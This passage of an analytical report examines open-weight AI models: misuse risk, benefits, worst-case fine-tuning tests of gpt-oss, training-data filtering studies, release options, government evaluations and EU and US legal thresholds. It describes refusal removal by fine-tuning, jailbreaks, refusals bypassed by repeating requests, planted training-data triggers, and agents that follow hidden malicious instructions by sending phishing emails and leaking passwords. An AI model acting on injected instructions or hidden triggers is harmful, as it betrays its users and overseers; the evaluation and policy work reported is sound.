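A model's size is a poor guide to the harm it causes. The clearest harm that Kapoor and colleagues found came from image generators small enough to run on a phone. Being large probably reduces casual misuse of a model like K3 and gives cloud companies and providers a chance to notice the rest, but it does little to stop organised criminals and almost nothing to stop a government.

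### The benefits of open weights

Independent research depends heavily on open weights. Scientists who study how a model works internally need its weights, and those repeating an experiment need a model that its owner will not retire. Some studies require a model without safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who simulated how people behave online, including abusive behavior that most closed models would suppress. AISI also uses open weights for some of its own safety research. Weights alone are not enough for every study, since tracing a model's bias to its source would also require the training data.

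Privacy is a more everyday benefit of open weights. A bank or hospital can prompt the model, or fine-tune it on confidential records, without sending that data to the developer.

Many companies can sell access to the same open weights, and this competition lowers prices. According to Cybernews, the British financial company Revolut reported cutting its coding costs by 90 percent after it moved 2,000 engineers from closed American models to open Chinese ones. But Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to have little effect on how few companies supply chips and computing power.

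Open weights also let users change the rules on what a model may say or do, which the developer of a closed model sets alone. The Cato Institute adds that a variety of models makes it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information.

If a country holds a model's weights, no foreign company or government can switch the model off. But this control is only partial, because a government that runs a Chinese model on its own servers still doesn't know how the developer trained it. The Manhattan Institute cites research showing that as few as 250 planted documents in the training data can create a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. It also says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted such a trigger.

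These benefits, like the risks, should be measured against the open models already available. A hospital that already runs GLM-5.2 privately has most of the privacy it wanted, so a stronger open model would give it better answers but little additional privacy. Publication helps most where no adequate open model exists, which is often also where it adds the most risk.

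## Testing and protecting a model around its release

Tests before release matter more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall published weights. They are also harder to do well, because people may use the model in a form the developer never tested.

### Why testing the released version is not enough

Developers have often estimated the harm an open release could do by measuring how often the model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the version the developer ships. The result can be misleading, as it was for gpt-oss-120b, a model made by their employer, OpenAI. The model scored about zero on one set of open-ended questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained a copy to comply and gave it extra training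 in biology, the copy beat the human experts' score of about 20 percent. Some of the gain came from the extra training, but some was ability that the refusals had hidden.

Users can also connect a model to a search engine or other tools that the developer did not include in its tests. A test of the shipped model is still useful to a company that will run it unchanged, but it gives only a minimum estimate of what attackers could do with the model.

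### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger of its two versions. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker was a skilled group that had good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then acted as that group, using OpenAI's own training methods.

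Wallace and colleagues first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version to do well at biology using a web browser, and another to solve practice hacking challenges. OpenAI also tracks whether models can improve themselves, but they left this out because they thought gpt-oss was far from any dangerous level.

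The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" in both fields. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For biology, the team also compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
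| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on three | Usually the best, often by little |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About the same on average | 3–5 points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 |
| Hacking contests and simulated networks | No better on any | Not compared |

The fine-tuned model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the extra training raised the model's score on professional-level contests by less than the margin of error, and no model, including o3, got through any of the simulated networks without hints. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it mostly failed for general reasons such as poor use of time.

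Repeated attempts could partly make up for this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that about 367 tries per challenge would raise the success rate on professional contests to 75 percent. An attacker on a live network would probably set off alarms long before that, but someone searching published code for flaws could keep trying.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance open models' abilities in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

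OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model before comparing it with other open models. This made the others look weaker than they could be, so the comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added. However, OpenAI may have underestimated the maximum ability that a better-prepared attacker could get from gpt-oss, because it used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try putting back the dangerous documents it had filtered out of the original training data.

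Comparing gpt-oss with o3 also made the result look more reassuring than it was. In July 2025, OpenAI had decided to treat a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on the outside tests, so it may not have been far below the High threshold. OpenAI also set that threshold and made the final decision itself, although it asked outside groups for comments.

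Even so, this is a much better basis for a release than a count of refusals. Any company that can train a very large model should be able to do the anti-refusal part, because it needs only a short extra round of training.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can filter the training data by deleting documents on a dangerous subject before training starts. If the model never learns the material, a user cannot get it from the model simply by removing the refusals.

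In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the filtering of training data on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They removed text related to biological weapons and measured what the models still knew with harmless questions about related biology. In the strictest version, they deleted every document flagged by a list of keywords, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data.

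The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models. After 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text, the models still had much less of this knowledge than an unfiltered one, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the other safeguards the team tried.

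In absolute terms, 305 million tokens is not much. The attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost perhaps a hundred dollars to rent. O'Brien and colleagues say that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing time, and note that the question set and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. For a published field of science, an attacker might find much of the text for free.

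Filtering also fails if the information is in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage before the question, the filtered models answered well. A user could supply such passages with a search tool, although someone who can find the right papers may not need much help from the model. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented the filtered models from using the passage to answer well. No safeguard they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

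The method can remove facts that appear in relatively few documents, but other researchers have had less success using it to stop abusive language, which does not depend on special knowledge. It would probably be hard to use against hacking, because much of the skill involved is ordinary programming.

### Filtering at larger sizes

The 2026 studies' results on model size are encouraging, but their models were smaller than those O'Brien and colleagues used. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They found that hiding only the medical words in documents did less damage to related knowledge, such as general biology, than deleting whole documents.

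Both methods worked better as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with the medical words removed predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were deleted instead, the model did no better than an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the computation. If the trend continued, filtering would be very effective in the largest models, but Kimi K3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study, which is too big a gap to assume that the trend holds.

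Developers may also be able to make a removed ability harder to restore than filtering alone does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interrupted normal training with short steps that pushed the model away from medical text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker would then need more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the lost ability as after filtering alone.

In October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) still named Rathi and Radford's work as the most relevant on scale. This suggests that nobody had published a proper test on a very large model by then. Such a test would require training two versions of the model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, which would nearly double the training cost.

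The closest evidence at that size comes from gpt-oss, and it is discouraging. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. Halving a subject is much milder than removing it, and the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about thorough filtering. It does show that a developer's claim to have "filtered" the data means little unless the developer also says what it removed.

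### Ways to release a model

A developer that is unsure about a model has several alternatives to publishing it immediately. They differ mainly in what the developer can still enforce afterwards.

| Choice | What the developer can still enforce | What ends or limits that control |
|---|---|---|
| Delay publication and sell access first | Filters, account closures, changes to the model | Publication |
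| Give the weights to vetted users | Who gets a copy, and on what terms | A single leak |
| Publish a smaller or older model | Full control of the stronger model, none over the published one | A rival's release of something as strong |
| Publish with licence conditions | Conditions on companies it can identify and sue | Users who hide or ignore the terms |
| Publish in full under a permissive licence | Almost nothing beyond keeping its name and notices on copies | – |

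Delaying the release of a model's weights is useful only if people use the time to test the model or prepare for its release. During the eleven days when Kimi K3 was available only as a service, the British and American institutes tested its hacking ability. They published their results four days before the weights came out, when Moonshot could still have postponed the release. A longer delay would also let software makers use the model to look for flaws in their products before attackers had their own copies.

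Vetted access works best if the users never receive the weights. Meta gave the weights of the first LLaMA only to people it approved, but they leaked in about a week. A developer can avoid this by letting approved users reach the model only through its own servers, although this gives up most of the benefits of open weights. The protein-model study describes a compromise, in which a developer trains the dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the model. The developer can then keep the full version for trusted users and publish a version without that part.

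OpenAI in effect chose to publish a smaller model, since gpt-oss was no stronger than o3 in the fields that worried it most. Another advantage of publishing an older closed model is that the developer has already seen how people misuse it. But the leading American companies do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear that rivals would train on the output, according to the Manhattan Institute. The institute proposes that companies seeking an exemption from competition law to cooperate on security should have to publish capable models on a regular schedule, once the models pass independent tests.

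Licence terms are good for dividing up money. Moonshot's revenue conditions apply to businesses that can be located and have lawyers, and these businesses will mostly comply. A ban on misuse in the same licence would do little to stop a criminal.

### What government testers found

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were larger. R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique (wording a request to get around refusals), compared with 8 percent for the American models.

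R1-0528 was also 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material it was working on. In simulations, agents built on it sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. This result matters most to companies that use the model in good faith. The jailbreaking result matters less than it seems for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, one of the four American models in CAISI's comparison.

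For DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in 2026, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. The table shows five of them.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting software in another language (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
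| Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |

DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6. That is true of the science and mathematics questions, but not of the three tests at the top, for which DeepSeek had not reported results. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad.

To combine the results, CAISI uses a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

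p(i,j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(i) − δ(j)))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. A single number cannot show that the two are nearly equal at mathematics and far apart at hacking, which is the part that matters for deciding how dangerous a release is.

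The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda. It contrasts CAISI's finding of a widening gap between the US and China with an independent index on which the gap has stayed about the same. The criticism is fair for the trend, which depends on the choice of tests, but it does less to undermine the individual scores.

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack networks. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. V4-Pro sometimes refused, mostly when a task involved reverse-engineering a program, but AISI got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

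Private companies have tested the models too. The security firm Irregular ran K3 on its own machines. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 did well on short technical tasks and was especially good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack by adapting published techniques. In A Security's test of web applications in November, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the only model that found every planted flaw at least once in three runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found flaws for $0.81 each, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models, although Infosecurity Magazine notes that these figures leave out part of the cost of a full scan.

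### What a poor result can still change

Moonshot published K3's weights on schedule. After that, a bad test result could still influence many people, but not anyone who already had a copy.

Inference providers can add their own filters or stop offering a model. A company that learns a model it uses is easy to hijack can restrict what the model may do without a person's approval, or switch to another model. Software makers can install fixes sooner if they know a public model can write attacks. The developer can improve the next version, and some customers will move to it. Governments can refuse to buy products that use the model. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that access to the American market could depend on passing safety tests.

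Most of these responses require people to know which model they are running. A House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. It also warned that the models' behaviour could differ in ways that ordinary evaluations might not detect. A good test result therefore doesn't rule out a hidden trigger planted through the training data.

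### Safety documents for the largest releases

The documents for gpt-oss set a fairly high standard in 2025. The table compares them with the public government evaluations of two much larger models from 2026.

| Question | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it help with hacking? | Tested by OpenAI | Tested by CAISI and AISI | Tested by UK AISI / CAISI |
| Does it refuse? | Yes for biological threats, no for hacking tasks | Occasionally for hacking tasks | Safeguards did not block hacking tasks |
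| Can it help with biological weapons? | Tested by OpenAI and SecureBio | General science questions only | Not covered |
| What can it do after hostile fine-tuning? | Tested by OpenAI | Not covered | Not covered |

The missing answers in the last two rows are the most important ones for deciding whether to publish. The evaluations of V4 Pro and K3 don't mention a worst-case test by DeepSeek or Moonshot, though either company may have run one. The institutes could not have fine-tuned K3's published weights, because none had been published yet. They could do so now, and the results would be the most useful addition to what is known about the model.

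Relying on the two government institutes in place of the developer's own safety report also calls for some caution. They choose which dangers to examine, and so far they have published much more about hacking than about biology. They also know less than the developer about the training data. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies said they had filtered their training data, but that none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

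### The White House framework

In August 2026, news outlets correctly reported that the White House would not test Chinese open-weight models under its new safety framework, but the exemption was broader. President Trump had signed an order in June for a voluntary system in which companies give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials described the system to leading American companies on 4 August.

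The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*, citing Bloomberg, says officials told the companies that their Chinese competitors' open models would not be subject to testing. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models") describes the exemption as applying to American models. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing several people briefed at the meetings, reports that the framework covers only closed models, so Chinese and American open models are both exempt, and that it states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

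The exemption changes little for Chinese models. The framework depends on companies wanting good relations with the US government, which a source told Axios China doesn't care about. CAISI can also test published weights without the developer's permission. It ran V4 Pro on cloud GPUs and had tested K3 less than two weeks before the meetings.

The exemption is harder to defend for American open models. A review before release is most valuable when the developer cannot correct a mistake afterwards, yet the framework applies only to models that can be changed or withdrawn. One argument for the exemption is that the government has more reason to examine the best closed models first, because open models have so far been weaker. That argument will no longer apply if an American company publishes its strongest model.

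Officials also seem to have had doubts about the exemption. At the same meetings, they told the companies that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). By 13 August the White House was reportedly preparing to do so (PYMNTS, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, 2026). But in September the government had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether it still exempted open-weight models.

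## Which large open-weight models the law covers

The White House framework is voluntary, but the European Union and three American states have passed binding rules. These rules impose duties on developers whose models or businesses pass certain thresholds, but none requires a developer to get permission before publishing weights. Their effect on open-weight models depends largely on what the thresholds measure.

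### What a threshold can measure

| Criterion | Example | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 FLOP in the EU, 10^26 in the three states | None, but often only the developer knows the figure |
| Parameters | One factor the EU can consider | Anyone can count them |
| Users | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Nobody can count people who run their own copies |
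| Revenue | $500 million a year in the three states | The developer may earn little from a widely used model |
| Capability | Comparison with the most advanced models | Anyone can test the model, but others can also improve it |

A compute threshold treats open and closed models alike, because the number of copies of a model doesn't change how much computation went into training it. But applying the threshold depends on disclosure, and Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much data it used to train Kimi K3. Counting parameters avoids that problem but is a poor guide to ability. Google's Switch-C, for example, had a huge number of parameters but was soon outperformed.

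A revenue threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but a small company can publish a dangerous model. Capability is the criterion closest to lawmakers' concerns, but it is the hardest to measure and can rise after release when people fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools.

### General-purpose models and the open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. This test comes from non-binding guidelines that will inform enforcement, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025).

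The threshold is low enough that practically every very large language model qualifies. By the usual formula for training computation, a dense model with 7 billion parameters passes it after about 2.4 trillion training tokens. The heavily downloaded search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 doesn't qualify, because it took far less computation to train and generates no text.

The Act's duties fall on a model's "provider", which usually means the company that developed it and put it on the market. (An inference provider, which only runs the model, is not normally a provider in this sense.) Every such company must do four things:

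- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to businesses that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two if they meet certain conditions, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use.

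This is easier to satisfy than the Open Source Initiative's definition, because the developer needs to publish only a summary of the training content and no training code. But the Commission's guidelines disqualify licences that restrict use above a certain number of users or require a separate commercial licence for some uses. Kimi K3's licence fails because large businesses selling access to language models need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 fails too, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users have to ask Meta for permission. The standard MIT and Apache 2.0 licences qualify.

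A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model. Uploading a model to an open repository does not count as charging, according to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose.

Developers outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there, but Article 54 of the Act contains an open-source exception. A Chinese company whose model has a qualifying licence therefore doesn't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the duty without this exception.

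### Systemic risk

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classes a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission designates it after deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

A developer that passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, for example because it is much weaker than the most advanced models, but the Commission decides. The compute total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The simple formula based on active parameters and tokens leaves these out, so outsiders are more likely to underestimate the total than to overestimate it.

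Developers of models with systemic risk lose the open-source exemption. They must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Developers who publish the weights can't fully meet some of these duties, because they can't monitor incidents on other people's machines and it is pointless to guard a file that anyone can download. The EU's voluntary code of practice therefore ends its security measures for the weights once a developer publishes them.

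The Commission bases its designations on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results and the number of registered users. Another criterion is whether a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which is presumed if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

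Passing 10,000 business users establishes only a model's reach. The Commission must still decide whether the model's overall capabilities or impact justify designating it as posing systemic risk.

### Why downloads cannot show 10,000 business users

Automated tests at two software companies can add more than 10,000 downloads to a model's count in a month, while an inference provider could serve 10,000 European businesses from one copy and add only one or two downloads.

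The public count also doesn't show where a download came from or whether the downloader was a business. The developer could learn a little more from request logs and gated repositories, but these don't cover anyone who got the model elsewhere.

The wording of the criterion is also a problem, because someone who downloads an ungated model doesn't have to register with its developer. On a narrow reading, a model that half of Europe's banks run on their own servers could have no registered business users. On a broader reading, customers of inference providers also count, and their account records are much better evidence than downloads. Adding up the providers' totals would still count a company twice if it used two providers, so the Commission would also need the customers' names.

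Moonshot itself sells access to K3 and presumably knows how many European businesses have accounts. That number would be a minimum for the model's European business users, and if it were above 10,000, nobody would need to count the copies.

### When someone who modifies a model takes on duties

Tens of thousands of people publish modified versions of open-weight models, but very few of them take on duties under this chapter of the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

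A third of DeepSeek-V3's original training compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or nearly 5 trillion tokens of further training. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Compressing or merging models requires little or no training, so a company such as Unsloth stays far below the threshold when it converts K3 to GGUF.

If the modifier can't find out the original compute, a fallback applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives it as a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. For K3 this makes an enormous difference:

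| If K3 is | Further training that makes the modifier a provider | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.3 trillion |
| Another general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 53 billion |

A company that trained K3 on another 100 billion tokens would become a provider only in the second case, and it might not know which case applied.

A modifier that does pass the threshold is responsible only for its modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It would have to document its own training data, for example, but not Moonshot's. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later versions count as the same model. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training K2 on nearly as many tokens as it had used the first time. Under the guidelines, K2.5 would still count as the same model as K2, though an outsider who did the same training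 would become a provider.

The amount of compute used to modify a model is a weak test of how much the modification matters. DeepSeek made Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model much better at mathematics by training it on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its own R1 model. This took far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model, and removing a model's refusals takes even less.

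The guidelines do contain a broader principle. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the test is a "significant change" in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, judged case by case, with the one-third rule as a presumption. The Commission could in theory use this principle against someone who published a version of K3 without safeguards, but its FAQ suggests it doesn't intend to do so below the compute threshold.

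### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. It came into force on 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. The delay doesn't apply to general-purpose models. In the chapter on those models, the regulation changed only the procedure for codes of practice. The Commission now assesses the codes but can no longer approve them by a formal legal act. The open-source exemption, the 10^25 threshold and the Annex XIII criteria are unchanged.

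From 2 December 2026, the regulation also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably produce such material without significant technical modification. According to the recitals, what counts as a reasonable correction should depend on how the system was released, including whether it was open source. The ban is likely to matter more for small image generators than for the largest language models. It is less clear how it applies to somebody who uploads only a model's weights, because it covers complete AI systems.

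The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Commission can demand information, test models, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model, though this would not remove other people's copies. The Commission doesn't have to announce every request for information, so a lack of public cases in the first few months would be little evidence of how it treats open models.

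### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the first of the three state laws, became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
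| Revenue that brings extra duties | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year |
| Security duty for weights | Until release | Until release | Until release |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Foreign developers | Covered if people in the state can use the model | Covered if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | Covered if people in the state can use the model |

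The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. Any developer above the compute threshold must publish basic information about the model before or at the time of release. A developer that also exceeds the revenue threshold must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its assessments of them. Catastrophic risks are those of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

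The amended RAISE Act does not prevent a developer from releasing a model. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendment removed that ban. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

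The developer must report serious incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. The developer of a closed model may find an incident in its own records, but the developer of an open one will often depend on the news, the police or a user to learn of it. The duty to protect weights covers only unreleased ones. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same limit in Illinois.

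The Illinois audits would be the most useful addition if a large developer published a model above the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that an independent auditor must check each year whether the developer is following the law. But the audit may come months after the weights are released, and it covers the developer's compliance rather than what others have done with the model.

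Few models are near the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says "only a handful" exceed it and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most models now above it are probably closed. For K3 to reach it, Moonshot would have had to train the model on about 160 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as many as K2.

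### Classifying three models

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B are useful tests of the thresholds because their developers published the numbers needed to estimate compute. Both came out before the main duties applied. Kimi K3 is more recent, but its developer disclosed less.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published | December 2024 | July 2024 | July 2026 |
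| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Unknown |
| General-purpose under EU rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | No | Yes | Probably |
| Licence meets the EU conditions | Unclear for the first version | No | No |
| EU deadline for compliance | August 2027 | August 2027 | On release |
| Above the states' 10^26 FLOP | No | No | Very unlikely |
| Developer's revenue above $500 million | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
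| Registered business users in the EU | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Llama 3.1 405B came out nine days before the AI Act came into force. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so Meta has three years from the model's release to meet the systemic-risk duties, and hardly anyone may be using it by then. Under the three states' laws, Meta's revenue is far above the threshold for a large developer, but this model used only 38 percent of the compute those laws require.

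DeepSeek-V3 shows that a compute threshold can miss a capable model. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, though it was trained with less than a tenth as much compute. The EU therefore presumes that Llama 3.1 405B poses systemic risk, but does not presume the same of V3. The Commission could correct this by designating V3 based on its capabilities, and it can also change the threshold as training becomes more efficient. But designation takes time, and V3's weights were public from the day it was released.

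DeepSeek-V3's original licence allowed commercial use but banned certain harmful uses. The licence could qualify for the open-source exemption because the Commission's guidelines allow some proportionate restrictions for safety, but DeepSeek's list of banned uses was fairly broad. DeepSeek released an updated version of V3 in March 2025 under the MIT licence, which clearly qualifies.

Later versions also complicate the dates. In August 2025, after the duties had begun, DeepSeek published V3.1, which it made by training V3 further. If V3.1 counts as the same model as V3, as the guidelines suggest, it may also share the 2027 deadline. In that case, a developer could keep releasing stronger versions of an old model for two years before having to comply.

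The number of training tokens for K3 is unknown, so it's unclear whether the model passed 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the systemic-risk duties apply. Even below that threshold, Moonshot must provide all the ordinary documentation and appoint a representative in the EU, because K3's licence doesn't qualify for the exemption. The Commission could find out whether the systemic-risk duties apply by asking Moonshot for the number of tokens.

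### When the developer is abroad

Suppose a German company's tool for sorting job applications runs on Kimi K3, which the company accesses through an American inference service. Moonshot, in Beijing, is still the model's provider under EU law. Hugging Face doesn't become the provider when the model is uploaded to its Hub, and the inference service doesn't normally become the provider by running an unmodified copy.

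The German company has its own duties as the provider of the hiring tool. Hiring tools count as high-risk, so from 2 December 2027 the company will have to manage risks, keep records and arrange for human oversight. It is also supposed to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information it needs, and the exception for free and open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models. It isn't clear how a company that has only downloaded K3 would reach such an agreement with Moonshot, since the two may have no contact beyond the licence.

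Responsibility can shift to another business if the developer clearly excludes the EU, as Tencent has done in the licences of several Hunyuan models. According to the Commission's guidelines, a business that builds such a model into a product for the European market becomes the model's provider. It would then need to document training it didn't carry out, and it would also be breaking Tencent's licence.

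American state law gives the inference provider even less responsibility. Companies that only host, license or deploy other developers' models are not "frontier developers" in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The RAISE Act allows penalties of $1,000 a day against "any person" who deploys or operates a large frontier model in New York without the required disclosure statement, but this clause probably doesn't reach hosts, because only large developers have to file that statement. A court could read it more broadly if a foreign developer never filed.

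Operating in New York is enough to bring a model within the territorial limit of the state's law, and California's law has no such limit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). If K3's training had passed 10^26 FLOP, a copy on a server in Brooklyn might bring Moonshot under the law even if the company had never done business in New York. The state could have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American assets. Only the state can sue under the New York and Illinois laws, according to Wilson Sonsini, so a person harmed by the model would have to rely on other law.

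Ordinary liability law may apply to the companies closer to the user. The RAISE Act leaves other legal duties in place and allows a large developer to argue that someone else caused the harm, such as a person who removed the model's safeguards. In the EU, new product-liability rules will cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026. They exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software. If the German company's tool caused the kind of harm those rules cover, the injured person could sue the company in Germany without having to sue Moonshot in China.

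## Export controls and proposed restrictions on open weights

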